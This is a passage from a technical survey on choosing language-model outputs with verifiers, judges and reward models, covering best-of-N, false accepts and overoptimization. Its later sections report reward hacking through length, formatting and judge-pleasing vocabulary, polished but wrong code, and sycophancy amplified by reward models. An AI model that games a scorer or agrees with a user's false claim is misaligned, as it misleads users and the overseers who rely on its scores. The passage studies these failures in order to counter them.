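Mathematics shows a similar pattern. In a study of how to choose training examples, *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted problems by how many attempts it took before a verifier accepted a solution. Human experts and two language models then rechecked a sample of the accepted solutions. The table gives the share that each checker found to be wrong.

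| Checked by | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion parameters | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The more attempts at a problem a verifier rejects, the harder the problem is likely to be, and the larger the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If it accepts half of all attempts at a problem, about 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If it accepts one in eight, about 37% are wrong.

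The judge models found at most about half as many false accepts as the human experts did. A developer who used one of them to measure $f$ would therefore underestimate it and overestimate the ceiling.

### Why a stronger generator needs a new threshold

Iyengar measured a different error rate, the share of wrong programs that the original tests accept, and found the opposite trend. On HumanEval+, the tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and this rate was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval+ and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+.

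Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but it measures something different. Stroebl and colleagues mainly compared the chance that an accepted program is wrong, which is higher for weak generators, while Iyengar measured the chance that the tests accept a wrong program, which is higher for strong ones. Both can be true, as the following example shows. It uses invented accuracies and Iyengar's false accept rates, and assumes that the tests accept every correct program.

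| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong | 900 | 150 |
| Share of wrong programs that the tests accept | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that the tests accept | about 14 | about 47 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

The strong generator is safer to use with these tests because so few of its programs are wrong, but the tests are much worse at catching the mistakes it does make. A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail in obvious ways, whereas a strong model's fail only on unusual inputs that the tests don't include.

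A developer who measures $f$ on an old generator and then upgrades will therefore overestimate the accuracy ceiling. If the new generator's programs were right 85% of the time and $f$ stayed at 1.5%, only 0.3% of accepted programs would be wrong, instead of 5%.

Verifiers that output a score are easier to fix. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, from the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With the same threshold for both, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would give. The larger model's answers, both right and wrong, had higher scores, so a higher threshold for that model corrected the imbalance.

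Resetting the threshold requires some of the new generator's answers, each labeled correct or incorrect. Fixed tests have no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

### Asking more judges

If one judge model sometimes accepts wrong answers, an obvious remedy is to ask several and go with the majority. Iyengar gives an exact condition for when this backfires. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ judge calls accepts. The precision ceiling with $k$ calls is lower than with one call if and only if

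$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, if voting multiplies false accepts by more than it multiplies true ones.

This can happen because voting reinforces the majority verdict on each answer. In one of Iyengar's examples, each call has a 75% chance of accepting any given answer from a group that makes up 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting any of the rest. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, but a majority vote over many calls accepts all of the first group and none of the second, or 60% overall. If the calls always agree about correct answers and accept 90% of them, voting doesn't change that rate. With a generator that is right 40% of the time, the accuracy ceiling then drops from 56% to 50%.

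Iyengar tested the condition using the verdicts of eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Going from one call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. The success rate changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine calls cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and slightly raised the share of correct ones accepted. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

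Those gains don't include the compute used by the extra calls. When each call took as much compute as a new candidate, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points lower on GPQA than the best division of the compute budget, and never using more than one scored 2.6 points lower.

Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. From the average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar\phi = 0.391$, Kohli calculated an effective number of independent votes:

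$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members had the same error rates but voted independently. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent errors, the rate of unanimous mistakes would have been around 0.02%.

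Asking the judges to reason in writing made their errors more correlated. Using one judge per company didn't help either, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent panel, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a plain majority vote on another.

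Some of these errors are debatable. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, and the majority view is an unreliable standard for those pairs. The simulation also used human disagreement as its measure of difficulty, so items that are easy for people but hard for every model count as correlated errors. Whatever the cause, though, a user of the panel still has judges that err together. The effective number was also about two on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, which is much closer to selecting candidates. There the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%, but a developer needs some correct answers to find out which judge is best.

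A differently trained scorer can add information that a vote lacks. Korman (2026, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*) trained a small model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a given answer, then scored each candidate by how probable its reasoning was under that model. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, this method's selection accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 75.3% for majority voting. But simple arithmetic can check Countdown answers perfectly, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method works on questions that lack such a check.

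### Returning the highest score

If the verifier outputs a score, the program can also use best-of-N. Iyengar proves that with enough candidates, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are correct. This limit can be higher or lower than the precision ceiling, which is an average over all accepted answers.

Take the problem from before, where the generator is right 20% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Two scorers can both fit this description and still differ at the top. Out of 1,000 answers, they might score them as follows:

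| Score | Scorer A: correct / wrong | Scorer B: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 60 / 10 | 40 / 30 |
| Middle (also accepted) | 120 / 70 | 140 / 50 |
| Low (rejected) | 20 / 720 | 20 / 720 |

If the program breaks ties at random, its accuracy is:

| $N$ | First accepted, either scorer | Highest score, A | Highest score, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 48% | 51% | 48% |
| 16 | 69% | 78% | 62% |
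| 64 | 69% | 85% | 57% |
| No limit | 69% | 86% | 57% |

With scorer A, choosing the highest-scoring answer clearly beats choosing any accepted answer. With scorer B, accuracy peaks at 62% with 13 candidates and declines as more are added. This is the same kind of overoptimization described for numerical rewards.

Real scorers can be more or less accurate than judges at selecting answers. Iyengar tested Weaver, an existing score that combines the outputs of many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, returning the candidate with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% for selection with a single judge call per candidate.

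Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, explain these results with a standard graph called the ROC curve. It plots the true accept rate against the false accept rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. They prove that for any one question, the accuracy of both best-of-N and resampling depends only on this curve and the generator's own accuracy. As the number of samples grows, and the resampling threshold becomes stricter, both methods approach

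$$\frac{m\,p}{m\,p + (1-p)},$$

where $m$ is the slope of the curve at its strict end, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. (If the strictest threshold still lets through some correct answers and no wrong ones, the limit is 100%.) For scorer A, the strictest useful threshold accepts 30% of correct answers and 1.25% of wrong ones, so $m = 24$ and the limit is 86%. For scorer B, $m$ is about 5.3 and the limit is 57%.

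They also show that adding candidates can reduce best-of-N accuracy only if the curve is not concave, meaning it gets steeper somewhere as the threshold loosens. Scorer B's curve does this because its middle scores are more reliable than its top ones.

If the curve is concave, resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. With scorer A and a threshold that accepts only top scores, resampling needs about 14 samples on average and is right 86% of the time, compared with 77% for best-of-14. Best-of-N always draws the same number of samples, whereas resampling stops as soon as an answer passes the threshold. But resampling is harder to run in parallel, and a developer can't set the number of samples in advance. In experiments with Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500, Dorner and colleagues found that resampling was ahead at small budgets and that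 best-of-N caught up at larger ones.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) takes a similar approach but also accounts for the generator's coverage. It reports that coverage and the ROC curve together determine exactly how far a sampling method falls short of the best policy.

### Predicting the result of more samples

Dorner and colleagues prove that, when a scorer's ROC curve is unknown, developers generally can't use its accuracy on a few candidates to predict its accuracy on many. If best-of-N accuracy levels off below 100%, there are other scorers whose accuracy is almost exactly the same up to any chosen $N$ but then goes to 0% or 100%.

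The usual summary of a scorer's quality doesn't help much either. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, determines the gain from drawing a second candidate, which is

$$p(1-p)(2\,\text{AUROC} - 1).$$

The shape of the ROC curve also matters. Scorers A and B have similar AUROCs, 0.91 and 0.89, but the gap in accuracy between them grows from three points with four candidates to 28 points with 64. Dorner and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind on GSM8K, where verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well at small budgets, but the larger one did better as the budget grew.

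Measuring the verifier's errors directly works better than extending a curve of past success, at least for pass-or-fail selection. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, starts with a pilot in which a developer labels candidates as right or wrong, usually 8 to 64 per task. It estimates how task difficulty and verifier errors vary, puts these estimates into the success formula and chooses how to divide the budget between generators, samples and judge calls. On tasks outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, was at least 2.5 points worse than the best choice in at least one setting.

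The estimates have to account for judges being more reliable on some tasks than others. When Iyengar used error rates averaged over all GPQA questions, the formula predicted that nine judge calls would add 10.0 points with 64 candidates. The actual gain was 4.8 points, and a version that used each task's own error rates predicted 4.6.

The method also needs a pilot on a generator similar to the one in use. When Iyengar calibrated it with small pilots on the oldest SWE-bench systems, its forecasts for newer systems were far too low.

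For highest-score selection, a simple curve fitted to the pilot predicted success on SWE-bench better than SPLIT did, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3 for SPLIT. The outcome depends on the few answers with the most extreme scores, and a small pilot contains hardly any of them. With 16 candidates, SPLIT's forecast was 2.4 points too high, but it was 7.4 points too low when Iyengar replaced the measured tails of the score distribution with normal ones.

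## Experiments that track true quality as more candidates are scored

A pilot with labelled answers is practical in mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a test suite exists. For advice, researchers need many human judges to measure the true quality of the best of 1,000 answers, because judges disagree and the differences are small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

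### A reward model in place of people

They worked with the prompts of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows written instructions. The generator was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, served as the "gold" standard, so true quality meant whatever score this model gave. The experiment ran as follows:

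1. The generator wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. Best-of-N picked the answer with the highest proxy score, and the gold model scored the winner.

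The gold scores were adjusted so that the generator's ordinary answers averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. As the number of candidates $N$ grew, the proxy score of the selected answers kept rising, while their gold score rose and then fell.

They described the gold score with a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the generator's own. Then

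$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the height of the peak, but that is its location.) At twice this distance, $d = \alpha/\beta$, selection is no better than returning a random answer. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

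| $N$ | 1 | 10 | 147 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Gold score | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0 |

The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Drawing 1,000 candidates instead of 147 loses little quality, though the extra 853 answers are wasted. Changes in the proxy matter much more. Halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and move it from 147 candidates to 24 million.

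Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. A developer who tracks only the proxy score is therefore relying on the quantity that was harder to predict, and which doesn't show when true quality starts to fall.

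### Bigger proxies, more data and reinforcement learning

Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict this peak for a given proxy size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass and 0.693 for guessing, while a single pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to selection, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them.

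A 6-billion-parameter generator wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it than the smaller model did, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both models. The comparison covered only these two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

The same proxies can also guide reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights to raise the score. The gold score followed a different curve in this case, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, and reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N both to improve the answers and to make them worse. A divergence that is safe in training may therefore be well past the peak for best-of-N. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues also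 found that adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though they thought this might depend on their settings.

### What the gold model cannot stand in for

One of their prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, selection returned these answers:

| $N$ | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
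| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy's preference for the tornado is the kind of error the experiment was designed to catch. But the gold model also went wrong, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the answer to the riddle. By the experiment's own measure, going from 10 candidates to 30,000 improved the answer. (The clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.)

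The design can show how a scorer trained on a limited number of comparisons diverges from the judge it imitates, but not how far that judge departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call the latter a second source of overoptimization and say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves this out. For example, they cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

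The experiment may understate the problem. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may share mistakes that don't show up in the gold score. Human labels are also noisier than the gold model's, which always favoured the answer it scored higher. On the other hand, the smallest proxies are much weaker than anything a developer would deploy. The rise and fall in quality is solid evidence about selection with a learned scorer, but the $N$ at which quality peaked doesn't apply to other systems.

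### Guided search that prunes the right path

Gao and colleagues left beam search to later work. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared it with plain repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. The two kinds of scorer were an outcome value model, which estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to a correct answer, and a process reward model.

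They measured coverage and matched the two methods by the number of finished solutions. The search kept one in eight of the candidates it generated at each step, so it wrote far more text for each finished solution. Despite that advantage, it fell behind:

| Benchmark and scorer | Falls behind at | Gap in coverage with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, process reward model | 16 solutions | about 5 points |
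| MATH, outcome value model | 4 solutions | about 20 points |

With a single finished solution, the search was over 20 points ahead of repeated sampling on GSM8K. As both returned more solutions, the search's coverage still rose, but more slowly. When Yu and colleagues kept eight paths but generated more candidates to choose them from, coverage failed to improve and sometimes fell. This is closer to overoptimization, because the scorer was choosing from a larger pool each time.

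Wrongly pruned paths explain most of the failures. Once the search discards its last path that could still succeed, it cannot recover, whereas repeated sampling doesn't prune any paths. If a solution has ten steps, and the search has an independent 95% chance at each step of keeping at least one good path, it will still have one at the end only about 60% of the time.

To see how often this happened, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted a path as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77–89% of failed searches with an outcome value model, valid paths were available at some step and the search kept none of them. In the rest, the generator had produced no valid path at some step. On MATH, one correct completion out of 16 was enough for a path to count as valid, even if it was a lucky guess. Some of the discarded paths therefore probably had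 little chance of success, so these figures slightly overstate the scorers' errors.

Search guided by a value model fell furthest behind repeated sampling on the hardest problems, where guidance would be most useful. With DeepSeekMath and an outcome value model, search with 32 solutions trailed repeated sampling by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest. Leaving the hardest level out of the training data widened the gap on that level to 33 points.

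These results don't show that repeated sampling gives the user better answers. More samples produce a correct answer to more problems, but the final selection may miss many of those answers, as it did with Brown and colleagues' 10,000 samples.

### What high-scoring answers exploit

Some of the weaknesses that selection exploits are already present in human judgement. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbot responses, found that length had the strongest association with ratings. Responses one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points, after adjustment for the prompt, the model and the response's position. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points. People also tended to prefer the longer of two samples from the same model, a comparison close to choosing between two candidates, though the association was weaker.

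Formatting has a similar association with votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 comparisons from a French website where people choose between two models' answers. Answers that used one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 54%. Neither study proves that people are being fooled, since a longer answer can be more informative and bold text can make it easier to read. However, a reward model trained on such votes can fit them without learning to distinguish useful length from padding, and best-of-N will then favour the most extreme cases.

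Agreement with the user is easier to test, because the user can be plainly wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user suggests a false answer or challenges a previous one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

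On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for reward models of 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N to answers from a different model that had not been instructed to agree or disagree. As $N$ grew, the selected answer endorsed the user's mistake more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others.

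The same scorer can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others, which an average over all prompts would hide. The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect, because the instruction to agree may also have made the style warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone.

Judge models can also favour answers for their wording. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a prompt change raised the share of explanations that a judge model passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The developers were optimizing a prompt, but best-of-N could favour explanations with that vocabulary in the same way.

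Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for exploits in code. They used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models, on five tasks with checkable answers, and scored them with 13 reward models. That gives 65 pairings of a reward model with a task. In six of them, the top eighth of responses by score were correct less often than the average response. All six were on the programming task, MBPP+:

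| Reward model | Correct programs ranked above wrong ones | Best $N$ | Accuracy lost by $N = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |

For the last four models, a single random program was better than any selection. Nemotron is by far the largest model in the table, so size alone does not prevent this.

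The wrong programs with top scores looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, more often had valid syntax and a description of the function, and were 13 percentage points more likely to come with prose outside the code. But they less often included examples or assertions that would test the code. Gui and colleagues stress that these are correlations, so they don't establish which features raised the scores. The researchers also included a deliberately naive scorer that favours verbosity, and its top-rated responses were worse than average on all five tasks. A preference for length doesn't explain the one clear failure they found in mathematics, where the highest-scoring answers were shorter than the rest and less often had a clearly marked final answer.

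The drop also depends on which model generated the programs. Eurus lost 1.1 points between its best $N$ and 32 candidates on programs written by Llama-3-8B, but 17.8 points on those written by Claude 3 Haiku. All six reward models in the table did well with some generators and badly with others. If a developer tests a reward model on one generator's programs and then switches generators, a selection step that had improved results could start to make them worse.

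### Where the decline does not appear

In mathematics, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem and checked them against the answer key. When the reward models saw the question and the answer in the usual format, accuracy changed as follows:

| Reward model | MATH-500: best $N$, loss by 256 | GSM8K: best $N$, loss by 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1B | 24, 0.5 points | 12, 0.7 points |
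| Skywork 3B | 160, 0.1 points | 12, 0.5 points |
| Skywork 4B | 256, none | 24, 0.3 points |
| Tulu-3 8B | 64, 0.5 points | 16, 0.3 points |

None of these losses is distinguishable from chance. On GSM8K, drawing more than about two dozen candidates brought no benefit but did no clear harm. In mathematics, accuracy clearly fell only when Tulu was given just the answer, presented as if the user had written it. Accuracy in that setup peaked at four candidates and then fell by 6 points. There was no clear decline when the question was blanked out but the normal chat format was kept, so the unusual format was probably part of the cause.

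The proofs allow for a flat or rising curve, and a curve that is flat up to 256 candidates may still fall later. On GSM8K, for example, Cobbe and colleagues saw quality fall only after about 400 candidates. Gui and colleagues also ran simulations with known error distributions, in which quality never declined when errors were normal and independent of quality, but did decline when they were clearly heavy-tailed. When the tail was only slightly heavy, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although theory predicts that it eventually returns to the level of a randomly chosen answer. Papers that propose remedies, such as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), do report declines, but they are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because researchers can demonstrate a remedy only where plain best-of-N fails.

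Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors independent of quality can't fully explain the cases where quality falls. They attribute the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause, but Starling is a reason to doubt that they are the usual one. Kwa and colleagues found that Starling's scores on ordinary text looked roughly normal, yet it was one of the two most harmful scorers in the programming experiment. This fits their suspicion that errors depend on the quality of the answer.

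The measured declines are also much gentler than the worst case. In the invented example above, going from 147 candidates to 60,000 lowers the gold score by a third of a standard deviation. Over the same range, the error term in Huang and colleagues' bound, which grows with $\sqrt{N}$, becomes 20 times larger. Gao and colleagues' formula can't hold indefinitely either, because it lets the gold score fall without limit. With enough candidates, the quality of best-of-N settles at that of the generator's highest-scoring answers.

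The proofs also show that a scorer can rank typical answers well and fail only at the very top, as in the exploit example, where the scorer ordered 98% of pairs correctly. Gui and colleagues produced a milder version in simulation, where a scorer with 83% accuracy on pairs still caused a large decline in true quality. The reward models that failed in the programming experiment, by contrast, ranked pairs of programs at about chance accuracy or worse, and an ordinary accuracy test identified the dangerous cases almost as reliably as a test of the top scores alone. But with only 32 responses per prompt, the experiment was unlikely to detect a flaw confined to one answer in a thousand.

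## Selection rules designed to resist reward hacking

Developers could avoid overoptimization by stopping at the right number of candidates, but they rarely know that number. Researchers have therefore designed selection rules that limit how much the highest score counts, so that a large pool of candidates does less harm. Developers still have to choose a setting for each rule.

Suppose that a generator can write only five answers, all equally likely, and that the scorer rates them 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With a large pool, best-of-N always returns the answer rated 0.9. Three alternative rules spread the choice more widely:

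| Score | Generator alone | Soft best-of-N, λ = 5 | χ² rule, β = 0.2 | Random pick from the top 40% | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 6% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 9% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 15% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 68% | 55% | 50% | 100% |

### Giving lower scores a chance

Soft best-of-N draws $N$ candidates, scores them, and returns candidate $i$ with probability

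$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x, y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda r(x, y_j)}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, soft best-of-N chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. With $\lambda$ fixed, the distribution of its output converges as the pool grows. In the earlier example, where 1% of answers are worthless exploits with top scores, ordinary best-of-N has an expected quality of 0.82 with 10 candidates and almost 0 with 1,000. If each answer's score is its rank between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N with $\lambda = 10$ has an expected quality of 0.81 for any very large pool.

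Khalaf and colleagues add their own rule, Best-of-Poisson, which runs ordinary best-of-N with a random number of candidates, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. With $\mu = 9$, it draws 10 candidates on average, and between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time. The rule's theoretical advantage is that, for any given average score rank, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible. But it does not correct the scorer's errors, and true quality can fall as $\mu$ rises, just as it can with $N$.

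The tuning method HedgeTune chooses $N$, $\lambda$ or $\mu$ using a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true-quality ratings. It converts the scores to ranks and looks for the setting at which expected true quality stops rising. For soft best-of-N, this happens when rank and true quality are uncorrelated among the answers the rule selects. A positive correlation means a larger $\lambda$ would help, and a negative one means $\lambda$ is already too large.

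HedgeTune's search relies on the claim that quality has at most one turning point, which is not always true. In the earlier counterexample, it could return the lower of two peaks. With Newton's method, one of the procedures the paper suggests, it could even return the low point between them.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the rules on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set true quality equal to the proxy score except among the top-scoring responses, where quality fell as the score rose. When quality fell this way among the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once there were around 50 candidates.

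They then trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, much as Gao and colleagues had done. In runs where best-of-N's performance rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak and stayed there. Where the small reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores its scores.

HedgeTune needs ratings of true quality, which developers tend to lack. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating it once, using a judge model or a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. The chosen setting then depends on that model's mistakes. The calibration sample must also be large enough to contain the scorer's rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 is an exploit, a sample of 1,000 answers will usually contain none.

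Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, tested soft best-of-N on prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour. They sampled up to 256 answers from a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model and had a language model judge how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model, harmlessness scores fell for large pools under best-of-N, and fell less under soft best-of-N. Using a stronger reward model made much more difference than softening the selection rule. Scores rose from about 0.5 to over 0.8 with the stronger model, whereas nearly all scores with the weak one lay between 0.48 and 0.52.

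### Limiting how much likelier an answer can become

Soft best-of-N approximates the best possible trade-off between average score and KL divergence. Huang and colleagues show that limiting KL divergence can fail to give the best guarantee, however well someone tunes the limit. Their rule, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead. It aims for the distribution $p$ that maximises

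$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\hat r(y)] \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right],$$

where $\hat r$ is the score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator's distribution. The penalty grows with the square of how many times likelier an answer becomes. The solution is

$$p(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot \max\left(0, \frac{\hat r(y) - c}{\beta}\right),$$

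where the normalising constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the five-answer example with $\beta = 0.2$, $c$ is 0.35. The answer rated 0.9 becomes $(0.9 - 0.35)/0.2 = 2.75$ times as likely, so its probability goes from 20% to 55%. The answer rated 0.2 is below $c$, so its probability falls to zero. If $\beta$ were 0.06 or less, the rule would always return the top answer.

The squared penalty limits the coverage coefficient $C$ from the earlier regret bounds. If the scorer's typical error is $\varepsilon$, its average error on selected answers is at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. In the example, $C$ is 1.95, which gives a limit of $1.4\varepsilon$, compared with $2.2\varepsilon$ for always returning the top answer. In exchange, the average score drops from 0.9 to 0.74.

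A program can't compute this distribution directly, because it sees only samples from the generator. It approximates it in four steps:

1. Draw $N$ candidates and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the $c$ for which $\max(0, (\hat r - c)/\beta)$ averages 1 over the pool.
3. Draw new candidates one at a time, accepting each with probability $\max(0, (\hat r - c)/\beta)$ divided by $(R_{\max} - c)/\beta$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.
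4. Return the first candidate accepted. If $N$ draws produce none, return one further draw.

If the highest possible score is 1, the program accepts the answer rated 0.9 85% of the time and the one rated 0.4 8% of the time. It needs 3.25 draws on average. When the same method is used for a KL penalty, the number of draws can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is on the order of 22,000 draws instead of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

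In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used one batch of candidates for both stages and fell back on best-of-N if the program accepted none. They compared the rule with best-of-8,192 using several reward models, including OASST, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and ArmoRM, which is larger and more accurate. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy compared with a single random answer.

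| Generator | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, χ² rule | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, χ² rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

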